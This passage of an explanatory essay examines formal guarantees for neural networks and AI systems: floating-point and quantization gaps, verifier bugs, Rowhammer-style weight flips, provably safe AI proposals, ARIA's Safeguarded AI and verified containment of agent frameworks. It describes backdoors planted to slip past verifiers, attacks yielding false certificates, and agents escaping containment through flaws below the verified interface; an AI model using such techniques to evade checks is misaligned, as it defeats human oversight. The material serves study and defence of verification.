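A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, small relatives of the networks behind today's language models, have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but their designers had already cut them to two or three layers to make verification easier. Other problems in the competition concern power grids, the remaining life of aircraft parts, and the stability of a controller for a small drone.

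The proofs often cover only tiny ranges of inputs. In one set of problems, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Networks that can be certified for larger ranges are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to be easy to certify. It classifies 84 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for 66 percent of the images it is also provably robust to changes of up to 2 out of 255 in every color value. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 out of 255, the figures are 57 and 35 percent.

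Proofs about language models cover only parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other words in the text, in single layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. These bounds fall far short of proving a property of everything the model might write.

### A number that disappears

The bounds above used exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8. If a chip starts with 100,000,000, adds 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. It gets the correct answer, 1, if it subtracts before adding.

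This can break a certificate even for a network with two neurons. Suppose the first neuron outputs the input x and the second always outputs 100,000,000. The network adds the two outputs, subtracts 100,000,000, and answers "stop" if the result is more than 2. In exact arithmetic, the result is x. For the input 4.1 with ε = 0.3, the result lies between 3.8 and 4.4, so a verifier certifies the answer "stop".

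On a chip that adds in the order given, the sum for 4.1 rounds up to 100,000,008, so the result is 8 and the network outputs "stop". For 3.9, the sum rounds down to 100,000,000, so the result is 0 and the network outputs "go". Because 3.9 is within the certified distance, the certificate is false on this chip, though it holds on a chip that combines the two large numbers first.

The informal proofs of binary search contained nearly the same mistake, but with integers. For neural networks, rounding can cause problems in both the network's calculations and the verifier's, since both run on computers.

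In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to attack neural network verifiers systematically. They searched for inputs to a trained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose structure and weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

Some complete verifiers use an optimization program for part of the work, and that program also rounds. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network that triggered numerical errors in this step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity later tested that network on eight verifier set-ups in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). The network fooled three of them, all of which used optimization.

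Jin and colleagues' *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) looked for adversarial examples inside certified distances, where there should be none. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, the certified distance is exact because it is the distance from the input to the boundary. The paper's attack still found adversarial examples inside it, and also inside a more cautious distance that a well-known verifier had calculated for a neural network. In the easier version of the attack, the distance from the input to the adversarial example only had to be short enough as computed by ordinary software. In the harder version the true distance had to be short enough, and the attack still worked sometimes, though less often. The paper proposes a defense that calculates with intervals and always rounds their ends outward.

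### How much rounding matters

These attacks don't show how often rounding breaks a certificate by accident. The best evidence on that comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) by Toby Murray, who also led the work on seL4's confidentiality proof. The experiments used a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It calculates with exact fractions, so rounding could occur only in the network itself.

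The certifier relies on a number L, the most that one class's lead over another can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, moving the input by ε or less cannot change the answer. This check takes milliseconds, and researchers have recently applied it to networks with billions of parameters.

Murray first looked for any false certificate on three ordinary image classifiers running at 32 bits. A simple search found 30 for each network, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. People use distances between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks, and at those distances a search around the certified test images found no false certificates. Rounding errors are usually too small to matter there, because L overestimates how sensitive a network is and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

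The result changed when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and canceled it in the output layer, much as in the two-neuron example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 and 370 false certificates on the other two networks, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent, and the search could have missed others on all three.

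So the danger depends on where the network came from. People who trained a 32-bit network themselves have little reason to worry about rounding at ordinary distances. But a certificate that ignores rounding isn't reliable for a downloaded network, because someone may have altered the weights in a way the certifier doesn't detect.

Murray also provides a repair. Raising L doesn't work, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In the two-neuron example, 3.99 gives 0 and 4.01 gives 8. The new check keeps L and subtracts two extra terms from m, the lead that the chip computed:

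`m − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0`

E₁ is the most that rounding could have changed the lead at x, and E₂ is the most it could change the lead at any other input within ε of x. The argument needs both because L applies only to exact arithmetic. It uses E₁ to bound the exact lead at x from the chip's result, L to bound the exact lead at the other input, and E₂ to bound the lead the chip would compute there.

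The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had disproved. It lost few good ones except on one network, and running the network at 64 bits before deployment recovered most of those. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The method covers only simple layered networks, and at 16 bits the error terms grow too large for it to certify anything useful.

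### The same network on another machine

A certificate that holds for the network someone examined can be false for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues call a verifier "practically sound" if its certificates hold for the deployed network, and they argue that no verifier they know of meets this standard.

Researchers planted backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits that was about 98 percent accurate. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a network misbehave under some condition, in this case how the machine does arithmetic. One neuron computed 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and its output decided whether the network behaved normally. The altered network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly at 64 bits and 0.11 percent at 32 bits.

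A second network's output depended on the order in which the machine added numbers. That order depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the machine processes together. On one graphics processor, with the same software, the network scored 0.11 percent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed them ten at a time. An image's label could therefore depend on whether the network processed other images with it.

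The researchers ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks. All ten caught the easiest of three order backdoors, but six missed the next one, and all ten missed both the hardest one and the precision backdoor. The hardest order backdoor adds 512 ones and a huge number, then subtracts the huge number. The result is 512 if a machine adds the ones first, but 0 if it starts with the huge number, because each 1 is then lost to rounding. None of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered this backdoor.

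For most of the missed backdoors, the verifier's result was still correct for exact arithmetic. As with seL4 and Spectre, the theorem was true of a model that left out something an attacker could use. But the seL4 team had published a warning about timing, while many neural network verifiers are advertised as sound "under floating-point arithmetic", which a user could easily take to cover the deployed network.

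Szász and colleagues suggest making the machine's arithmetic deterministic and having the verifier use the same order, precision and rounding, but they don't propose a practically sound verifier. Murray's error terms offer another solution for the networks they cover. These terms allow for the worst order of additions, so they hold for every order, although the Rocq proof assumes one fixed order.

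One can also verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight software verifiers did on 912 verification tasks. ESBMC settled 162, the most of any tool that gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another tool, PeSCo, wrongly declared at least ten of the programs safe. General-purpose tools therefore can't yet reliably verify the programs that run neural networks.

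Quantization widens the gap between the verified network and the deployed one. Companies often store a network's weights with fewer bits before deployment to save memory and time. Suppose a network answers "stop" if 0.4a + 0.4b − 0.6 is positive and "go" otherwise. With a and b both 1, the result is 0.2, so it answers "stop". If someone rounds the three constants to whole numbers, the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the answer changes to "go". Real quantization is much finer, but a certificate for the original weights still doesn't apply to the new ones, just as a proof about one binary doesn't apply to another.

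In Murray's first search, running the same three networks at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit raised the distances at which it found false certificates several thousandfold, to between 0.0004 and 0.009. Those distances are still below the ones people use, but they are no longer negligible. Szász and colleagues mention a more hopeful option, quantizing to fixed-point numbers, whose rounding error has a known limit that a verifier can take into account.

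The weights can even change after deployment. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to graphics memory, where networks usually keep their weights while they run. The attack flipped bits in the memory of NVIDIA's A6000, a common workstation processor, and reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models. A single flip can change a weight from 0.5 to 32,768 if it hits the highest exponent bit in the 16-bit format. A certificate for the original network is still valid, but it doesn't cover the altered network now in memory.

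NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair some flips. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors and concludes that error correction is not a secure defense. Other researchers had already used flips in graphics memory to take control of the whole system, and an attacker with that control wouldn't need to change individual weights.

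### Bugs in the verifiers

Unlike Lean or Rocq, most neural network verifiers return an answer without a proof that a separate program can check, so the whole verifier is part of the trusted computing base. If one verifier certifies a property and no other tool can find a counterexample, outsiders can't easily tell whether the verifier is very good or has a bug.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether neural network verifiers are sound. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks on other nearby inputs. Strong attacks failed to find 206 of the planted errors. Any verifier that certifies a range of inputs containing one of them is unsound.

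The test exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed because both used the library auto_LiRPA. Some networks divide an image into blocks and replace each block with its average. The library relied on the assumption that each block starts where the last one ends, and it computed wrong bounds without warning for networks whose blocks didn't. Its developers have fixed the bug. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, certified at least 90 percent of the planted errors in small transformers. Its developers suspect the way it used an outside optimization program, but the exact cause is unknown.

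Marabou had already had a similar public failure at the 2023 competition, where it reported proofs for every problem in the transformer set and the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT got full marks because the judges count a proof as wrong only when somebody produces a valid counterexample. The set's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition therefore can't show whether ACT is right about all 200.

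Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the judges have run the network on a fixed version of the software, and a counterexample must satisfy the original conditions exactly. A tool still gets its points if its counterexample misses the output conditions by no more than 0.0001, but the judges then don't penalize tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

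The 2026 competition also included problems from SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on them and α,β-CROWN received one. Vibecheck, which Claude Code wrote in two months, received no penalties on these or any other problems and came second overall. That is a good record, but it comes from testing. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check, and some researchers have built verifiers that produce them. Requiring such proofs would bring neural network verification closer to Lean, whose users can already check each other's proofs.

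### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

Even with exact arithmetic, a faultless verifier and perfect hardware, a certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same for inputs near x, and that answer may be wrong.

Ghiasi and colleagues' *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this. Suppose a network answers "stop" if x is more than 2 and "go" otherwise, and ε is 0.5. An attacker starts with a picture of a stop sign for which x is 4, and alters it until x is 1 without making it look unnatural. The network now answers "go", and it gives the same answer for every input between 0.5 and 1.5, so the altered picture receives a valid certificate. The change doesn't violate the original picture's certificate either, because it is much larger than ε.

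The Shadow Attack makes changes to real images that are mathematically large but leave the picture looking natural. It chooses them so that the network gives a wrong label with a certificate for a large distance. According to the paper, this doesn't invalidate certificates, but a certificate shouldn't be treated as a sign that the label is correct.

Later work found that publishing a certificate with every answer can help an attacker, even if all the certificates are true. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that a certificate reveals a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example, so an attacker doesn't need to search any closer. The resulting attack found smaller changes 74 percent more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent.

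Another response has been to choose better ranges. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns slanted handwriting, which greatly changes many pixels without changing the digit. Its designers trained a second network to produce slanted versions of an image and joined it to the classifier, so that a verifier can cover every version the second network produces for a range of settings. Six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. This property is closer to what people care about, but it relies on the unproved modeling assumption that the second network produces the slants found in real handwriting.

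The sentence classifiers in the table above have a similar weakness. Their designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checked whether a small network gives the same label everywhere in the box. This property was false in 662 of the 1,080 cases, but each counterexample is a point in the box that may not match any sentence. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where a proof would not apply. The verification does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

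### Which failures match

The table compares these failures with the closest software cases. "Exact" means that the same kind of assumption failed for the same reason.

| Failure in a neural network proof | Closest software case | Match | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof uses exact numbers and the chip rounds | Binary search, with integers of unlimited size | Exact | For simple layered networks at 32 bits |
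| Batch size or precision changes the answer | A proof about one binary when people run another | Close | Partial |
| Flipped bits change the weights | Rowhammer and seL4's page tables | Exact | None that is secure |
| A shared library computes wrong bounds | The overflow in Lean's runtime | Close | Fixed |
| A wrong label has a valid certificate | KRACK, where the theorems about Wi-Fi stayed true | Partial | None in general |

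The parallel with KRACK is only partial. After that attack, researchers could write down the requirement that the Wi-Fi proofs had missed, and then prove that the countermeasures keep the keys secret. For an image classifier, the missing requirement is that the label match what the picture shows. But nobody has a formal definition of what a picture shows, which is why people train networks to recognize pictures.

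## What would a guarantee about a general-purpose AI system have to assume?

A guarantee that a general-purpose AI system is safe needs a formal description of how the system's actions affect the world and a formal definition of which effects are acceptable. Robustness certificates need neither, because they concern only whether a network's answer changes when its input changes slightly. But a general-purpose system writes code, gives advice and places orders, and whether any of this does harm depends on facts outside the computer.

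### Proofs from an AI system nobody trusts

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker that can handle ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system could therefore write a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification, and people would run the program only if the checker accepted the proof. Humans would control the specification and the checker.

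Hardware would enforce this. Chips would refuse to run a program without an acceptable proof, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check a formal rule before each sensitive action. Tegmark and Omohundro call this arrangement a provable contract, and they want further contracts to govern changes to existing ones.

The programs that carry these proofs would generally be ordinary code, because the workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. A network would do the learning, and AI tools would then rewrite what it had learned as code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in how they learn rather than how they run. This plan assumes that what a large network has learned fits into code that someone can verify. They admit that an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn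 all its own knowledge into code, which may be too late, so they also hope that a separate system could extract the knowledge by examining the network.

The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The argument for "only" uses Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may well find. But the theorem implies only that the violation occurs in some situation that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. A proof may be missing only because the axioms leave out something true. For example, the array read from the first section is safe if no caller ever supplies a negative number, but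 its safety can't be proved until that assumption is added to the axioms.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, develops this proposal into a family of approaches, each with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result may be a proof that no violation can occur, or an upper limit on the probability of one.

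The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include more possibilities than will actually occur. A proof within the model cannot confirm that the model meets this requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Top level |
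|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 5: fuzzing that also watches the system's internal states | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

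They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8. A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. If the verifier is at level 9 but the world model is a black-box simulator (level 1), the proof is rigorous but applies only to the simulator, which may differ from the real world.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an accurate model of human users, the world economy or an ecosystem by hand. Machine learning could produce one, but learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people nondeterministically, which means that the model allows a set of possible behaviors and the verifier has to prove the property for each of them. Nobody then has to predict what people will do, but the property is harder to prove. If the model lets pedestrians step into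 the road at any moment, nobody can prove that a moving car will never hit one.

The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that bound is about 37 percent, so a system that runs for a long time needs an extremely reliable model. Someone also has to estimate ε from observation, because the proof doesn't supply it.

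Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. That may be so, but people might not be able to audit the model such a system uses. Their best answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Others can then dispute those beliefs, and while the system runs, engineers can watch for signs that they are false. The paper recommends a trusted backup that takes over when such signs appear, which assumes they appear in time.

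### A DNA synthesizer that refuses dangerous orders

Both papers use the example of machines that make DNA to order. In the most ambitious version, the machine needs a proof that a sequence is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI agent that uses a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. They also suggest a less ambitious version, a machine that provably cannot make the pathogens on a list. Omohundro later proposed a machine that makes only sequences carrying a digital signature from a body that has judged them safe.

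The table lists what these guarantees have to assume.

| Assumption | Where it enters | Tested formal model today? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of harm covers every harm that matters | In the proof of safety; otherwise left to the people who write the list or sign | No |
| Someone can tell what a sequence would do in a human body | As above | No |
| The chemistry produces the sequence in the machine's memory and nothing else | All versions | No |
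| The control software meets its specification | All versions | Yes, for software of this kind |
| The processor and memory behave as their model predicts | All versions | Partly, since the usual models omit faults such as Rowhammer |
| Nobody can forge a signature | Signed orders | Partly, since the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard |
| Sensors detect any tampering | All versions | No |
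| The machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof | All versions | No |
| The people who write the list or sign are competent, honest and in control of their keys | List and signed orders | No |
| Every machine that could make the sequence has these controls | All versions, if the aim is to protect the public | No |

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge several of these gaps. Their list of open problems includes a formal framework for hardware "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers", formal models of tamper detection, sensors whose readings people can prove valid, and chips that people can inspect for hidden flaws.

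Even a perfect model of physics would not settle the biological questions because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The list and the signature avoid this difficulty by leaving the biology to people. The theorem then guarantees only that the machine obeys the list or checks the signature, which is much easier to specify. It does not guarantee that the list is complete or that the officials judged correctly.

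### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson published a critique of both papers in 2024, and Omohundro replied at length. Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers had formally verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

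Omohundro replied that engineers already build reliable bridges by following precise rules, and that an AI system could prove in Lean that its design follows them. Another participant pointed out that these rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow them too. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this is why people need proofs covering everything an adversary could do. The objection is especially serious for this proposal, which is meant to accept designs from AI systems that nobody trusts. The specification would have to exclude every bad design, including ones no honest engineer would think of.

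Dickson also objected that the worst threats are too complex to model. Dickson argued that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. For example, a weight on an ideal spring always has the same total energy E. The energy stored in the spring is ½kx², where k is the stiffness and x the stretch, and it can't exceed E. So x never exceeds √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. This proof covers an unlimited time, but it depends on knowing a quantity that stays constant, and nobody in the discussion offered one for a virus in a human body. For DNA, Omohundro relied instead on signed orders, which don't require the machine to have a model of biology.

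A simulation would also need data about its starting point. Dickson cited a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro did not answer this directly, but argued that the known laws of physics already predict every experiment under everyday conditions. Others disputed this. Some who accepted it still doubted that it helps, because engineers can't use those laws to calculate how large objects behave and have to rely on approximations and measurements.

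Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with modeling and specification only when it was too late. Omohundro called the timing the biggest challenge. Progress on proofs has since been very fast, as Anthropic's work on 123 libraries shows. That progress doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about modeling, because the proofs rely on models of RISC-V and Linux, which people designed and documented. A model of the human body would have to be built without a design to work from.

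Dickson's last objection was that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Checking would require continual inspections, and giving inspectors access would create security risks. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet couldn't check at all. Omohundro proposed records of manufacture and maintenance that come with proofs, and sensors that erase a machine's cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. These would help, but the buyer would also have to assume that the factory, the records and the sensors can be trusted.

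Omohundro also said that critics had misread the proposal. He said it was mainly about ordinary software, hardware and access controls, not about deciding which DNA is safe. That position is easier to defend, but the stronger one that Dickson attributed to the proposal does appear in the 2023 paper, which says that AI for biochemical design would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

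### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, criticized the same proposals in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify, and that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. The second claim is too strong, since Murray found no false certificates at ordinary distances in unaltered 32-bit networks. Neither claim weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's plan much, because they don't want to verify neural networks.

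The talk's criticism of world models is more damaging. Anyone using a world model still has to show that it matches reality, so Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues could answer that writing down the assumptions helps people ask those questions, but it helps only if the model is simple enough for someone to read and challenge. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

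Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace general-purpose AI. Ordinary code would do worse at the tasks machine learning is best at, and users could easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, accepts much of this and, like Harrison, holds that a proof connects code to its specification but not the specification to the world. Dougherty has also given up on verifying neural networks, largely because of a 2024 study of toy transformers in which the computation a proof required grew almost as the cube of the network's width. Dougherty still wants verified software around AI systems, as one imperfect layer of defense among several. Dougherty reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specification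 and world.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple had the chance to put these ideas into practice at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in a program called *Safeguarded AI*. The program's budget is £59 million, according to the agency's page on it. Work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team that would train specialized AI for this purpose. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that many of the necessary abilities would probably soon arrive by default. The agency redirected the £18 million set aside for training to software tools for modeling and proof.

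The agency then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The plan had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI systems that go through it, so both developments weaken the original proposal, however good the proofs become.

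Nora Ammann now directs the program, with Dalrymple as an adviser. It focuses on cybersecurity. The call for projects that closed in July 2026 had two tracks, one for building verified components and one for adversarial evaluation. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, which will test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. Work on the tools continues. For an earlier project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies to test applications.

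In the new thesis, Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit. Ammann also treats Dickson's last objection as an open problem, since someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system they have.

### A guarantee about an agent's actions

One of the eight new projects is about containing AI agents. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives an example of such a guarantee. It verifies the agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file, but proves nothing about the model itself.

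Moon and Varshney's formal model treats the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any action of a fixed type. The proof therefore has to hold for every action the AI could return, whatever its training or aims. They applied this method to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with a policy of three rules. The agent may read only files inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. If the AI returns an action that breaks a rule, the framework does nothing.

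The proof uses refinement. Moon and Varshney first show that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then show that a more detailed model starts in a matching state, and that whenever it takes a step, the abstract model can take a matching step in response to the same action. By induction, every run of the detailed model has an abstract counterpart. A final condition ensures that the detailed run obeys the policy because its abstract counterpart does.

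Ordinary refinement is enough here because each rule can be checked one step at a time. Proving that secret files do not influence what the agent sends out would require a stricter method, as seL4's confidentiality theorem did.

Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, checks the proof and compiles the framework to Python. The theorem applies to the running system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney also trust the policy, the definitions that match the models to each other and to real events, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the framework.

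The paper says its theorem doesn't cover direct Python calls or any file or network access that bypasses the interface. It also doesn't cover concurrency, timing and side channels, bugs in Python, flaws in the operating-system kernel, or hardware faults. The paper's example of a kernel flaw is Copy Fail, which remained in Linux for nearly a decade. It recommends running the framework inside a sandbox, a separate layer that restricts what the whole process can do.

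Moon and Varshney describe the guarantee as independent of the AI's capability. This is true of the theorem, which allows for every choice the AI could make. But the guarantee also assumes that every effect passes through the interface, and whether that holds may depend on capability, because a more capable system may be better at finding flaws in the layers below it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the AI says, so an agent with permission to send messages could send a false one without breaking the policy. Moon and Varshney leave honesty and manipulation to other methods, since judging them requires interpreting what the words mean. The PocketFlow policy also leaves out some of the dangers that motivate the paper, such as irreversible payments, which would need their own rules. The strength of any such policy depends on how narrow the interface is. If a framework lets an agent run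 arbitrary commands, a proof that it used only the permitted interface guarantees very little. PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on frameworks with dozens.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that it wouldn't just describe the existing code. For comparison, they also ran a version in which the model could see the code. One test used an agent that retrieves documents, which the standard template for safety properties had no field to describe. The model that could see the code identified the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. The rule about that field then applied to nothing, so it was vacuously true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, including one for vacuity.

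## Would AI guarantees fail in the same way as verified software?

Dafny's acceptance of a vacuous rule shows that a guarantee about an AI agent can fail as guarantees about software have. Whether such failures would be common is harder to say. Few guarantees of this kind exist yet, so people have to argue from the record of verified software. The argument has four premises:

1. A proof tells people something about a real system only if its assumptions are true of that system.
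2. Some assumptions behind verified software have been false, and nobody could have certified beforehand that all of them were true.
3. The assumptions behind a guarantee about an AI system would be at least as hard to get right.
4. Someone or something will run into the false ones.

If all four are true, guarantees about AI would fail in the same way that guarantees about software have. These failures would not necessarily cause harm, because a system can keep behaving well after an assumption has failed, and people may fix the problem before it hurts anyone.

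Defenders and critics of provably safe AI both accept the first premise. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give it an exact form for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and robots that software controls. Let m be the model, x the data and other material that engineers used at design time, w the real machine, and e the conditions it meets in use:

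`if (m, x) has the property and the assumptions hold for (w, e, m, x), then (w, e) has the property`

A common assumption is that the inputs a machine receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. The proof concerns only m and x, so checking this assumption requires observing w and e.

### Can anyone certify the assumptions?

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, offers a general theory of why security guarantees fail. It lists nine difficulties in three groups.

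| Group | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Nobody knows every property that matters | An Android tool hid the cropped part of a picture without deleting it, which researchers noticed five years later |
| Properties | A precise definition misses some cases | A list of forbidden system calls omits one that also lets an attacker run code |
| Reasoning | An assumption is false | Bognar and colleagues found nine exploitable assumptions behind two processor designs with security proofs |
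| Reasoning | The attack happens below the level of the model | Rowhammer |
| Reasoning | Some methods examine only some runs | Years of fuzzing missed a division by zero in the security program Suricata |
| Reasoning | No method can answer every question about programs | Rice's theorem |
| People | Trust has to stop somewhere | Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to programs and to new copies of itself |
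| People | Other aims compete with security | Vendors want to release products quickly |
| People | Few people look for flaws without a reason to | The price of an attack on a phone affects how many people search for one |

Böhme concludes that people must generally assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. This is sensible advice for a defender, but the nine difficulties don't prove that every such system is flawed. The examples show only that each difficulty affects some systems. Rice's theorem, for instance, rules out a single procedure that decides a question about the behavior of every program, but people can still prove a particular property of a particular program, as the seL4 team did.

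*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents that produce software, gives a better argument for the second premise. It describes two gaps that a proof does not close, as in Harrison's chain: a requirement gap between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap between the real world and the description of it that a test or proof uses.

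Engineers can narrow the model gap, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that it is closed. That would require showing that the model omits nothing important, which reasoning inside the model can't do because the claim is about what lies outside it. If engineers add a missing detail, the larger model may still omit something else. Real-world testing doesn't rely on the model, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. Releasing the program may create new conditions by changing how people behave.

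The requirement gap is just as hard to close, because people often can't state a rule until they see something break it. A developer could train a program to predict people's judgments, but the program might match every recorded judgment and still get the next one wrong.

The argument doesn't apply to bounded settings. Suppose we only want an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 for each pair of inputs, under the fixed rules of Boolean logic. The model contains all 65,536 pairs, so one can certify that both gaps are closed. A claim about the adder's speed, power use or behavior when hot would need a larger model, and the gaps could return. Checking a mathematical proof is also bounded, because only the formal system is relevant, although someone may still have translated the original conjecture into it incorrectly.

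The second premise is therefore true of open settings but false of some closed ones. Even in open settings, an assumption that nobody can certify may well be true. For example, most bridges stand even though nobody can certify that their engineers thought of everything.

### Which assumptions would be harder?

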